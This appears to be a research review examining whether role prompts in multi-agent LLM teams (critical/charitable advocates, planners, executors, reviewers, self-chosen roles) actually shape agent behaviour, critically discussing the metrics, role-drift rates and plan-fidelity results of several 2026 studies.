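Some roles are defined by a point of view instead of a task. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, studied such roles in TRUST, a system that grades political statements. A critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate each assess a statement, and a rule-based supervisor combines their scores into a grade. The advocates run on different models, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash for the critical one, GPT-5.2 for the balanced one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the charitable one. The critical advocate should look for weaknesses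 and the charitable one for what is right or well meant. If one of them changes sides, the supervisor still receives three assessments, but they no longer represent the three intended perspectives.

The study used 30 statements in English and 30 in German, on subjects such as rent control, the minimum wage and immigration. An advocate assessed each statement five times. Another model, Mistral Large, then classified the stance of each assessment as critical, balanced or charitable. Dietrich counted an advocate as keeping its role if this classification matched the role.

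Dietrich tested the original system on the English statements. The critical advocate kept its role in 80% of texts and the balanced advocate in 89%, but the charitable advocate did so in only 15 of 150, or 10%. The classifier judged 69 of the other 135 critical and 66 balanced. A stance picked at random would have been charitable about a third of the time.

Dietrich describes such departures with four metrics, which place the roles on a scale: critical is −1, balanced 0 and charitable +1. The charitable advocate's counts show how they work:

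- Expected Drift Distance is the average distance between the assigned and the observed stance. With 69 texts two steps away and 66 one step away, it is (138 + 66) / 150 = 1.36, out of a possible 2.
- Directional Drift Index is the same average with its sign kept. It is −1.36, because every departure was towards the critical side.
- Role Drift Index looks only at charitable texts that went wrong. It is 0.5 if they all became balanced and 1 if they all became critical. Here it is 204 / 270 = 0.76.
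- Entropy-based Role Stability measures how widely the classifications scatter, from 0 if they are all the same to 1.10 if the three stances are equally common. Here it is about 0.95.

The last of these metrics does not by itself measure fidelity, because a charitable advocate that wrote a critical assessment every time would score 0, the value for perfect stability. The metrics' names also use "drift" in a narrow sense. Each classification covers one text, so the metrics do not test whether an advocate moves further from its role over a conversation.

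The 10% figure is weaker evidence of disobedience than it seems. The charitable advocate's prompt included an instruction to give speakers the benefit of the doubt, but also an instruction, shared by all the advocates, that fact-checks always take precedence. When the fact-check contradicted a statement, an advocate that turned critical was arguably following the higher-ranking instruction. In separate runs, Dietrich used a revised prompt with an instruction to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even in statements the fact-check had contradicted. Claude then kept the charitable role in 39% of texts on the English statements, and Mistral Large in 67%.

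The remaining failures varied with how the advocates judged the facts. Each advocate rated the factual quality of the statement from −2 to +2. Under the revised prompt, Claude wrote charitably whenever it rated the statement +1, in 51% of cases when it gave a 0, and never when it gave a −1. Dietrich calls this the Epistemic Floor Effect, in which the model stops following the charitable role when factual support falls below a certain level. Gemini, the critical advocate, had the opposite problem. It tended to endorse statements it considered true, despite the instruction to criticise them, which Dietrich calls Role-Prior Conflict. Dietrich treats both as forms of a single mechanism, Epistemic Role Override, in which a model's view of the facts overrides its assigned role.

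The general pattern is plausible, but the 0% is weaker evidence for a fixed floor than it appears. The same model produced the rating and the text in the same run, so a tendency to judge a statement harshly would lead to both a low rating and a critical assessment. A rating from an independent source would be a better test. Mistral also kept the charitable role in 31% of English cases and 17% of German cases at a rating of −1, so the floor is not the same for every model.

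On Dietrich's figures, both roles failed completely when the facts were against them. The charitable advocate always failed at a rating of −1, and for statements with a positive rating, Gemini kept the critical role in none of 54 texts. Dietrich also argues that contradiction by the facts affects a role more than support does, because the critical advocate still kept its role in 78% of cases at −1, but that rating suits the critical role.

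The comparison between Claude and Mistral may also be biased, because Mistral is both an advocate and the classifier. Dietrich chose it as the classifier because it wasn't one of the system's original advocates, but it may classify a text as charitable more readily when the text is in its own style. When Claude left the charitable role, it often took the opposing side, while Mistral more often became neutral. Of Mistral's 144 English texts, 96 were charitable, 33 balanced and 15 critical. Switching sides is worse than neutrality for an overseer who relies on the label, because the system then counts the same view twice.

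### Plans that agents announce and then leave

An agent can also depart from a commitment it made itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model choose a way of planning and write a plan. An executor running on the same model then received the plan and worked in a general-purpose loop, choosing one action at a time in response to what it observed. The executor could read the plan, but nothing made it follow the steps. This setup closely resembles a planner and executor whose roles exist only in their prompts.

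The model could choose among four planning modes. A predefined plan is fixed in advance, while the executor of a sequential plan may revise the remaining steps. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals for several workers. In search mode, the system tries several plans and selects the best attempt. Oota and colleagues tested three recent open models on household tasks in a simulated environment (ALFWorld), two sets of web-browsing tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). A program compared each plan with the actions that followed. It accepted a run only if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, though other actions could come in between.

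| Tasks | Runs that kept the declared structure, by model |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% |
| WebArena | 42–68% |

The abstract's range of 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks omits the lowest result, which was 12% for the model Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench.

On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans, but only 39% of those with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven and 10% with eight to ten. The rate could fall this way even if the model were equally reliable at every step, because keeping to a plan means following all of its steps. An executor with an 80% chance of following each step, regardless of how many came before, would keep to a three-step plan 51% of the time, a five-step plan 33% and a ten-step plan 11%.

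Some departures are also sensible. If the plan is to search the cupboard and then the drawer for a mug, an executor that finds the mug in the cupboard has no reason to open the drawer. In sequential mode, revising the plan is even part of what the model declared, yet a run that dropped a step for a good reason would seem to fail the test. People also found these cases hard to judge. Two human annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.35. The program agreed with them at 0.31 and 0.34, about as well as another person would, but judgments of whether a run "kept the plan" are not very reliable.

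Oota and colleagues also built an executor for each mode, which is software that takes the agent through the plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 44% of tasks without a written plan and 48% with one given as text. With the executors, it succeeded in 56% using predefined plans, 63% using sequential ones, 84% using hierarchical ones and 92% using search. Search has an advantage that has little to do with fidelity to the plan, because it makes several attempts at each task. Hierarchical plans reached 96% when three retries were allowed.

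Success did not require finishing the plan, either. In hierarchical mode, DeepSeek-V4 completed all its declared steps in only 37% of ALFWorld tasks, less than half its success rate. Plan quality was also a poor guide to success. A model that graded the plans from 0 to 3 gave its highest marks to plans that led to only middling results, and for individual tasks the correlation between grade and success was never above 0.18. An overseer who reads a good plan in the log therefore can't infer that the executor followed it or that it caused the outcome.

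### Why the rates differ so much

The table gives each result as a rate of departure, so its figures for the advocates and the declared plans are the reverse of the ones above.

| Study | What the rate is a share of | What counts as a departure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | All failure labels | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Cemri and colleagues | ChatDev runs | Disobeying the role specification | 45% (CodeLlama-7B), 4% (Qwen-32B) |
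| Zhou and colleagues | ChatDev discussions, SWE-Dev tasks | At least one overstep in ten turns | 46% (Qwen2.5-7B), 43% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Zhou and colleagues | ChatDev discussions, SRDD requests | At least one overstep | 81% (Qwen2.5-7B), 62% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Dietrich | Texts by the charitable advocate, English statements | Any stance but charitable | 90% (Claude, original prompt), 61% (Claude, revised), 33% (Mistral, revised) |
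| Oota and colleagues | Runs with a declared plan | Any step missing or out of order | 32–88% |

The lowest rate is the only one that is a share of failures. If 100 runs had 600 recorded failures, and nine of those were role failures in nine different runs, role failures would make up 1.5% of all failures but affect 9% of runs. If the same agents then made fewer mistakes of other kinds, the share of role failures would rise even though the agents kept to their roles just as well.

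Rates per run depend on the length of the run, because a single lapse is enough for a run to count. An agent pair that oversteps in 6% of turns, independently of what came before, will overstep at least once in 46% of ten-turn discussions and 71% of twenty-turn ones. Qwen's 46% is therefore compatible with a team that keeps to its roles in the great majority of messages. To show that agents drift from their roles as a conversation goes on, researchers would have to report the rate turn by turn.

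The choice of model also makes a large difference. In ChatDev, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had rates between 43% and 46%, while Qwen-32B's was 4%. The close match among the small models may be a coincidence, since Cemri et al. and Zhou et al. used different tasks and counting methods. CodeLlama-7B is also older than Qwen-32B, so the two differ in more than size. All of these models are weaker than those companies now use for demanding work, so the ChatDev figures probably overstate how often a current model would make the same kind of mistake.

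Results for one model don't carry over to another system or even another set of tasks. CodeLlama-7B broke its role almost four times as often in ChatDev as in MetaGPT. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 46% to 81% when the requests changed but the two roles and the framework stayed the same.

Using a stronger model does not remove the problem when a role conflicts with something else in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than the small models in ChatDev, yet it had the highest departure rate in the table. It had been instructed to be charitable and to put the fact-check first, and changing the prompt cut the rate by 29 points. Before attributing a departure to the model, a developer should check whether the agent could have followed all of its instructions at once.

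## What changes when the role instructions are removed?

A planner that writes a plan but no answer may be following its role instructions, or its model might have written only a plan without them. Researchers can't tell which from runs with role prompts alone. They have to run the same team on the same problems without the instructions and compare the results, as Yang and colleagues did with their planner-executor-reviewer team.

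### One team with two sets of prompts

Both versions have the same three agents running on one model, with the same turn order, shared history and six-cycle limit. The researchers tested three models with published parameters: gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss each attempted 1,600 randomly chosen problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and Llama-3.3 attempted 400. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss also attempted 574 college science problems from SciBench.

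In the version with roles, the planner must not calculate or state a final answer, and the reviewer should approve only a complete answer of the right kind.

In the version without roles, every agent's prompt begins, "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The prompt then gives the problem, the shared history and the agent's position in the order, and ends by asking for the agent's current best answer and a tag that marks it as ready or not. The third agent's tag still determines whether the answer goes to the evaluator, so that agent controls submission without being told to review.

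The comparison tests whether removing the role contracts changes the results when model calls and information are held equal. Yang and colleagues test this separately for finding a first answer and for repairing a wrong one, since the instructions could matter for only one of these.

Calls are fairly easy to match between the versions with and without roles, but a difference in information is easier to overlook. In the version with roles, the evaluator's hint reaches the agents through a slot in their role prompts, so deleting those prompts also deletes the hint. The researchers built two generic versions, one with the hint in the shared history and one without it. gemma-4's role prompts appeared to help the team repair errors when compared with the generic version without the hint, but the generic version with the hint repaired more than the team with roles. There is no hint until the evaluator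 has rejected an answer, so the two generic versions are identical up to that point, and results for the first cycle and the first answer can come from either.

### A division that depends on the planner

When a generic prompt replaced the role prompts, functional collapse rose from at most 12% of first cycles to at least 85%. The table shows how often each agent stated its own final answer in the first cycle under each type of prompt.

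| Model | Planner | Executor | Reviewer | All three (functional collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 0% → 98% | 97% → 99% | 78% → 99.8% | 0% → 98% |
| gpt-oss | 18% → 90% | 91% → 95% | 82% → 96% | 12% → 85% |
| Llama-3.3 | 0% → 89% | 100% → 98% | 49% → 97% | 0% → 87% |

These figures come from the generic version without hints. In the version with hints, the collapse rates were 97%, 88% and 90%. Both versions use the same prompts in the first cycle, so the gaps of up to 4 points between them show how much the results vary between repetitions.

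The planner changed most. With role prompts, gemma-4's executor and reviewer already stated answers most of the time, and only the planner kept the collapse rate at zero. If the planner behaved as it does under the generic prompt, the other two behaved as they do with roles, and the three agents' behaviour was statistically independent, the collapse rate would be 74% for gemma-4 (0.979 × 0.973 × 0.781), 67% for gpt-oss and 44% for Llama-3.3. By this rough calculation, the planner accounts for about three quarters of the rise in gemma-4 and gpt-oss, but only half of it in Llama-3.3, whose reviewer also began to state answers far more often.

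Yang and colleagues conclude that the division of labour depends on a single rule, that the planner must not state an answer. The models followed this rule well, and Gemma-4 and Llama-3.3 never broke it in a first cycle. They kept to their roles much better than small models did in ChatDev. A ban on final answers is presumably easier to follow than a general instruction to act like a CEO.

However, not stating an answer is a low standard for planning. In the invented counting problem, a planner that wrote "33 + 20 − 6" but left out the 47 would count as having stated no answer, even though the executor would have only a sum left to do. The contract also forbids calculation, and the researchers tried to measure whether planners complied by looking for worked-out equations in their messages. This method agreed with a person's judgment on 90% of 72 messages, but it favours short messages, which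 have less room for an equation, so the researchers don't use it to measure how the agents divided the work.

The reviewer's figures are also hard to interpret. Even with role prompts, reviewers stated their own answer in 49% to 82% of first cycles. They may have solved the problem again, which would be a useful check, or repeated the answer they were approving. Yang and colleagues consider repetition plausible, but the measure can't distinguish the two.

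The planner's and executor's messages also share more numbers when the roles are removed. The researchers measured this overlap using Jaccard similarity, which divides the count of numbers found in both messages by the count found in either. They then subtracted the similarity between messages about different problems, since small numbers are common whatever the problem. For gemma-4, the remaining overlap was 0.16 with roles and 0.45 without them, and for Llama-3.3 it was 0.15 and 0.43. They conclude that the executor redoes the planner's work when there are no roles. But the executor can read the planner's message, so it may have copied some of the shared numbers instead of recalculating them.

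A language model also judged a sample of first cycles, 42 with roles and 56 without. It found some division of labour in every cycle with roles, and none in 86% to 100% of those without, depending on which model the agents ran on. The judge could infer from the messages which prompts the team had received, so its judgments aren't independent confirmation.

The rates depend on what counts as stating an answer. Under the loosest of three definitions, which counts any "therefore" or any equals sign followed by a number, the collapse rate with roles was between 33% and 89%. A planner could meet that definition by restating the numbers in the problem. Every model had a higher rate without roles under all three definitions, so the increase is better established than the 12% figure.

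The gap in the saved records, which affects most of gpt-oss's messages without roles, doesn't explain the increase either. Among first cycles that seem complete, gpt-oss collapsed in 82% of the 106 without roles and 12% of the 1,236 with roles. The 106 are a small part of the 1,600 and may not be typical, but their collapse rate is close to the overall rate.

### The first answers did not get worse

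If the division of labour helped the team to solve problems, its first answers should have become less accurate without roles. They did not.

| Model and problems | First answer correct, with roles | First answer correct, without roles |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 30.8% | 31.6% |
| gemma-4, SciBench | 79.4% | 79.4% |
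| gpt-oss, SciBench | 78.4% | 78.9% |

For gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.5. Llama-3.3 attempted fewer problems, so its interval is wider, from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 4.4. Gpt-oss gained 5 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 6.7. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss's answers vary between attempts, so extra solutions give the team more chances to be right, but they didn't test this. The gain almost disappeared on SciBench. The researchers report functional collapse only for Omni-MATH, so it isn't clear whether the SciBench teams divided the work in the same way.

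The "first answer" is the first one the evaluator grades, which may not come from the first cycle. A team with roles may go through several cycles before the reviewer approves anything, and if it never submits, the evaluator grades the answer the team has at the end. Among Llama-3.3's runs with roles whose first graded answer was wrong, the reviewer declined an average of 4.5 times before any submission, and in 205 of 276 the team never submitted. Teams with roles therefore often had more time to improve their first answers, yet those answers were no more accurate, which if anything strengthens the result.

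By the study's definition, the role contracts were not load-bearing for the first answer with these models and problems. The researchers had planned the comparison as an exploratory one, but decided only afterwards to analyse first answers separately. Yang and colleagues removed the text that told an agent to plan, but the agent remained and did other work, so an overseer can't conclude that the first agent could be removed without loss.

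A team whose agents all solve the problem also performs differently from a single agent. The gpt-oss team without roles solved 81.9% of the Omni-MATH problems even without the evaluator's hints, compared with 79.0% for a single gpt-oss agent under the same limit on calls. Gemma-4 did better alone, solving 86.9% of the problems, compared with 84.6% as a team with roles. The single-agent results come from an earlier set of runs, so small differences deserve some caution.

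### The generic prompt is also an instruction

The most important caveat about functional collapse is that the generic prompt, used when roles are removed, asks for a current best answer. The planner is therefore no longer forbidden to answer and is also asked to do so. The 89% to 98% of first agents that state an answer in this version are doing what the prompt requests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claim on the change between the versions with and without roles, not on the level of collapse without roles.

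But the generic prompt's request for an answer from each agent may also have caused part of the change. Two more versions of the team would help separate the explanations. One would keep the role prompts and delete only the ban on answering. If the planner still wrote only a plan, the ban would matter less than it seems. The other would use the generic prompt without the request for an answer. If the agents then began to divide the work among themselves, that would suggest the request had been suppressing a division that can arise without roles.

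For now, the experiment shows that the planner's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. It doesn't show that agents without assigned roles always do the same work, and other researchers have reported such agents becoming quite different from one another.

### Different habits in a group chat

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models, including Llama-3.3, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, into a group chat and gave them a brief for a made-up project, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a deadline of three months. A two-line prompt gave each agent its own neutral nickname, such as "Agent-A", and the other agents' nicknames, but didn't mention roles or how to behave.

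Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, coded all 13,786 messages in the study for these features:

- a short message with no real content;
- a comment on the conversation itself;
- a task assigned to another agent by name;
- two or more specific technologies;
- agreement with a named agent;
- a response to an agent that had crashed.

A feature counted only if both models found it. The models agreed with an average kappa of 0.78. A person also coded 609 messages and agreed with Gemini at an average of 0.73, with the lowest agreement, 0.56, on comments about the conversation. This check showed that the models had wrongly counted messages addressed to the whole group when coding crash responses, and El Kandoussi corrected the error.

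Each agent's profile lists how often it shows each of the first five features. El Kandoussi compared profiles by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two agents show the five features in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The average similarity was 0.56 in the mixed group and 0.85 in a group of eight copies of Llama-3.3. So most of the differences between agents disappeared when they all ran on one model, as they do in Yang and colleagues' team. But the comparison used copies of only one model, and copies of another might have varied more.

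Using different models was not enough on its own to keep the agents' behaviour distinct. When El Kandoussi gave the mixed group an empty prompt, similarity rose to 0.89. It also rose to 0.77 when the agents saw one another's real model names instead of neutral nicknames. All the agents then gave more technical detail, and they less often assigned tasks or agreed with one another. A name can therefore affect behaviour even when it assigns no duties. Model names can indicate the developer and the model's size, among other things, and the study can't separate the effects of each.

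El Kandoussi argues that the profiles emerge from interaction, because only 4% of messages from isolated agents had any of the five features, compared with 64% in the group. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since an agent with no one to talk to can't assign a task to a named colleague or agree with one. The drop in technical detail, from 39% of messages to 4%, is better evidence, because an isolated agent could still have named technologies.

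These features describe conversational habits more than a division of labour. Assigning tasks resembles a planner's work, but an agent in any role could write short messages or agree with others. Seven agents could have very different profiles and still each propose a complete plan for the app. The study also didn't measure the quality of the plans, so it doesn't show whether the differences helped.

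Agents came closer to a division of labour when they responded to a crashed agent. The mixed group included an eighth agent whose model was no longer available, so it posted only error notices. In the main series of 21 runs, agents responded to its absence 13 times. They mostly noted it, but twice an agent took over its work and three times one redistributed its tasks. El Kandoussi presents this as a degree of built-in fault tolerance, but it is unreliable, since no agent responded in 15 of the 21 runs.

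### Agents that name their own roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let agents choose their own roles. When she compared ways of organising them, all the agents in a team ran on one model. In her Sequential arrangement, agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the earlier agents' output, then either picks a role and contributes or declines to take part. Sixteen agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose 115 different roles over ten tasks.

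So copies of one model can at least give themselves different labels. Each of these agents could see which contributions already existed, which gave it an obvious way to differ. Dochkina reports that agents duplicated roles when they had to choose at the same time, knowing only their roles in previous tasks. Copies of a model are likely to make similar choices when they receive nearly the same input.

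The count of 115 is a count of names, so "security analyst" and "security reviewer" would presumably count as two roles even if the agents did identical work. Across a larger set of runs, Dochkina found 5,006 different role names with 8 agents and 5,010 with 64. Eight times as many agents produced only four more names, so the total is a poor measure of how finely a team divides its work. She didn't code the messages to check whether agents did what their chosen names implied, and labels that agents choose for themselves need that check as much as labels from a designer.

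Abstention is a more direct sign of behaviour, because an agent that declines to contribute leaves the work to others. In one comparison, agents running on Claude abstained 8.6% of the time, while agents running on GLM-5, an open-weight model, abstained 0.8% of the time. An overseer can learn from these rates that some agents did nothing, but not how the rest divided the task.

Dochkina also argues that self-chosen roles improve the work. On multi-stage tasks scored from 0.25 to 1, Claude's team scored 0.875 in the Sequential arrangement and 0.767 when a coordinator agent assigned the roles. Two other models showed similar gains. But only agents in the Sequential team could read their teammates' finished contributions, because the coordinator's team worked in parallel. Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of difference in information, and Dochkina's own explanation is that agents benefit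 from seeing completed work, so the gain may have little to do with who chose the roles.

The effects were much smaller in a more direct comparison of free and fixed roles with eight agents. Claude scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 and 0.574. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. But two models, with a gain of only 0.02 for Claude, are weak evidence for a general threshold, especially since the tasks were synthetic and another language model judged quality.

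### Cleaners and eaters

The clearest division of labour without labels comes from Cleanup, a game in which researchers could count agents' actions. Agents collect apples, which grow only if someone keeps a river clean. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents, each with its own adapter, a small set of additional weights adjusted in training. After training, three agents collected about 57 to 60 apples each and mostly stayed in the orchard. Three others collected none and stayed by the river, and the seventh hardly moved. The researchers applied the names "eater" and "cleaner" after seeing what the agents did.

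The same training method didn't produce a division of labour in a version of the cooking game Overcooked where each agent could reach everything it needed. The team earned a high reward, but each agent could still deliver meals when the researchers ran it alone. Each had learned the whole job, so the agents cooperated less than the team's score suggested.

The mathematics problems are more like this kitchen than like the river and the orchard. One model can attempt a whole problem, so nothing forces the agents to specialise. Agents have a stronger reason to specialise when a task requires work in two places at once.

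### Why the findings seem to disagree

The studies differ in what the agents run on and in what the researchers counted, as the table shows.

| Study | Models in the team | What the agents are told | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One model | Continue the work and give a current answer | Whether each agent states a final answer |
| El Kandoussi | Seven models | Their own nickname and those of the others | Five conversational habits |
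| Dochkina | One model | Choose a role or abstain | Role names and abstentions |
| *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* | Seven separately trained adapters | No role labels | Actions in a game |

Different models probably explain part of the disagreement, since El Kandoussi's agents became much more alike when they all ran on Llama-3.3. But they can't explain all of it, because Dochkina's agents chose different names while running on one model. She prompted her agents to choose a role, while Yang and colleagues gave theirs a generic prompt to produce an answer.

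The findings are also compatible, because seven agents can have distinct conversational habits, or sixteen can have distinct titles, while each agent solves the whole problem. Someone could test whether using different models is enough to divide the work by running Yang and colleagues' generic prompt with a different model in each position and counting final answers again.

### When the label fits

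Even a good match between label and behaviour can have several explanations. *CoEvolve* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinator breaks a task into stages and assigns them to three executors. In the tests, all the agents ran on the same model. Each executor had a persona, a short description of its character. Executor 1 was described as calm and methodical, Executor 2 as practical and focused on keeping work moving, and Executor 3 as a rigorous evaluator that looked for what might fail.

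The executors' work fitted these descriptions fairly well. On household tasks in ALFWorld, Executor 1 received most of the planning and Executor 3 most of the problem diagnosis. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Executor 2 received more of the checkout stages and Executor 3 more of the diagnosis. But Executor 1 also received most of the direct actions in ALFWorld, which sound more like Executor 2's job.

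Shi and colleagues do not conclude that the personas caused this pattern. Their caution is justified because the coordinator reads the executors' profiles when it assigns the stages. It may give diagnosis to Executor 3 because the profile describes an evaluator, even if the other executors would diagnose problems equally well. The label would then predict which agent receives the work without indicating greater skill at it.

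The executors also keep separate memories of past tasks, and the coordinator consults records of earlier assignments, so an early preference could reinforce itself. Swapping the personas but not the memories would help separate the effects of the two. If diagnosis moved to whichever executor had the evaluator's persona, the persona would be guiding the assignments. Hiding the profiles from the coordinator but not from the executors would then show whether the persona had any effect beyond the coordinator's choice.

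## Does a role name make an agent better at the job?

A designer who calls an agent "data scientist" may expect the title to make the model better at data science. If several agents run on one model, the designer may also expect different titles to make them approach a problem differently, so that each notices what the others miss. Many people also expect a team of named specialists to outperform a single agent. These expectations need separate tests, because a team could beat a single agent just by making more attempts, even if its titles do nothing.

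### Titles, procedures and tools

Orogat and colleagues tested whether role titles make an agent more skilled. They gave a GPT-4o-mini agent a dataset, asked it to write a machine-learning program that predicts one column from the others, and scored the program's predictions. Four of the datasets required sorting cases into classes: WiFi (two classes, 9 features), EU-IT (job positions, 23 features), Yelp (star ratings, 184 features) and Volkert (181 features).

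The researchers told the agent it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no title. They tested each version with nothing else added, with a request to write a plan before the code, with written instructions based on how experts work, and with a tool that described the dataset but didn't recommend a method. The tool's description included the type of each feature and the number of missing values. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a program finds most members of a class and wrongly labels few other items as members. Ranges in the table cover the results for the four titles.

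| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| A title and a request to plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Expert instructions, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert instructions and a title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| The tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
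| The tool and a title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

A title alone made almost no difference. On WiFi, the score was the same to the first decimal place with every title and with no title, which suggests that the agent wrote nearly the same program each time. Asking for a plan didn't help either.

The expert instructions produced the large gains. The largest gain Orogat and colleagues report is 58 points on Yelp, from 41.9 to 100. The instructions alone raised the agent's score to 96, so at most 4 of those points could come from a title. The researchers argue that the instructions helped more because a procedure gives the model steps to follow, while a title doesn't constrain how it processes the data.

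Giving a "data analyst" agent a data-analysis tool does not necessarily make it a better analyst. The tool helped only on WiFi, where the agent's problem seems to have been that it lacked information about the data. On Yelp and Volkert, the agent needed a better method, which the tool didn't supply. On EU-IT, the tool made the results worse, and Orogat and colleagues think it drew the model towards features the model couldn't use well.

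Titles seemed to matter once the agent had the tool. On WiFi, the researcher scored 78.6 and the data scientist 62.0. But no title was consistently better. The engineer, for example, came second on WiFi and last on EU-IT. The researchers ran each combination only once, so these gaps may be chance. The perfect score on Yelp is also somewhat suspicious, because star ratings are rarely so predictable. The instructions may have led the agent to a feature that reveals the answer. The finding that titles alone had no effect doesn't depend on that score, but it comes from one small and now old model. Orogat and colleagues caution that models that follow instructions better may respond differently.

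They also tested written plans on ten models, this time with mathematics and common-sense questions. One agent planned for itself, but a separate planner on the same model would give an executor much the same kind of text. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, a free-form plan raised the accuracy of the weak Qwen-7B from 13.0% to 28.7%. It lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.2% to 78.2%. Claude Opus 5's accuracy went from 97.7% to 96.8%, and the model took 2.7 times as long. Opus 5 had little room to improve on these problems, so a plan might still help it with harder work.

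### Role prompts that include a method

Hand-written role descriptions were an early way to specialise a language model. In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite examples from 2023 and 2024 and describe a more recent shift towards methods that alter a model's internal activations. They tested seven role prompts on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using five sets of questions. Averaged over all roles and questions, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.6% with Llama and from 69.7% to 69.8% with Qwen.

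These averages conceal some larger effects. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH) and medical exam questions (MedQA).

| Role prompt | Llama, MATH | Llama, MedQA | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 60.0% | 70.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematician | 58.4% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 59.0% |
| Doctor | 58.8% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 60.8% |
| Software engineer | 55.0% | 54.0% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
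| Skeptic | 51.4% | 64.2% | 70.0% | 58.8% |
| Average of all seven | 56.1% | 60.3% | 70.4% | 59.3% |

The doctor was the best of the seven at medicine with both models, as its title suggests. With Llama, it was also the best at mathematics, slightly ahead of the mathematician, which is hard to explain if the title works by calling up specialist knowledge.

A more likely explanation is the way of working that each prompt describes after the title. The doctor's prompt tells the model to consider several possible explanations and rule them out one by one, which could help with almost any difficult question. Because this method may be the useful part of the prompt, Zeng and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Orogat and colleagues. Someone could test this by deleting "You are a Medical Doctor" and keeping the instructions, then doing the reverse.

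Differences of a few points may also be due to chance. All the scores for individual roles are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that each set had 500 questions. A score near 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The 11-point gap on MedQA between Llama as a doctor and Llama as a software engineer is probably real, but most of Qwen's differences are too small to interpret.

A role prompt can therefore hurt as well as help, and a designer can't reliably predict which from the role name. Consistent with this, the first answers from Yang and colleagues' planner-executor-reviewer team were no less accurate without role prompts.

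### Do different roles make one model think differently?

Even if role names don't make individual agents more skilled, they could help a team by making its members' mistakes less alike. Suppose three agents vote on an answer and each is right 80% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

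Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different role prompts and had them answer 100 GSM8K questions. To measure how similar their reasoning was, Patel turned each agent's written reasoning into an embedding and compared the embeddings in pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.888.

Patel also reports an effective rank of 2.17 out of 3. Effective rank estimates how many distinct directions a set of embeddings covers, so three unrelated texts would score 3 and three identical ones 1. This is nearly the same finding as the similarity of 0.888, although it sounds like more diversity. On a common definition of effective rank, three texts with that similarity to one another have a rank of about 2.2.

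Patel calls this representational collapse. It differs from functional collapse, which depends on whether each agent states an answer, not on how similar the agents' reasoning is. A team could have either without the other.

The high similarity doesn't by itself show that the role prompts failed, because three solutions to the same word problem will share its numbers and vocabulary whoever writes them. The most useful comparison would be with three agents given the same prompt. If those agents had a similarity of 0.95, the roles would have added some variety, but if they had 0.89, almost none. The value also depends on the embedding model, since a different one gave 0.908.

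Similar wording also doesn't show that agents make the same mistakes, because two solutions can match almost word for word and still give different answers. For a team that votes, counting how often the agents are wrong on the same question would be more informative.

Patel tried to use the remaining variety by giving more weight to agents whose reasoning differed from the others'. This method answered 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. The difference is three questions out of 100, and Patel reports that results varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. Hints shared between the agents also contributed more than the weighting did. The results are therefore weak evidence that variety in reasoning improved the answers, although the method used 26% fewer tokens.

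Role prompts have a clearer effect on an agent's manner. Zeng and colleagues used prompts to make their two models show or suppress personality traits such as extraversion, and had Claude score the results, which averaged 8.3 out of 10 with both models. But a prompt that changes how an agent sounds may do little to improve its problem-solving. So a reader who sees a cautious skeptic arguing with a confident solver could easily overestimate how independent the two are.

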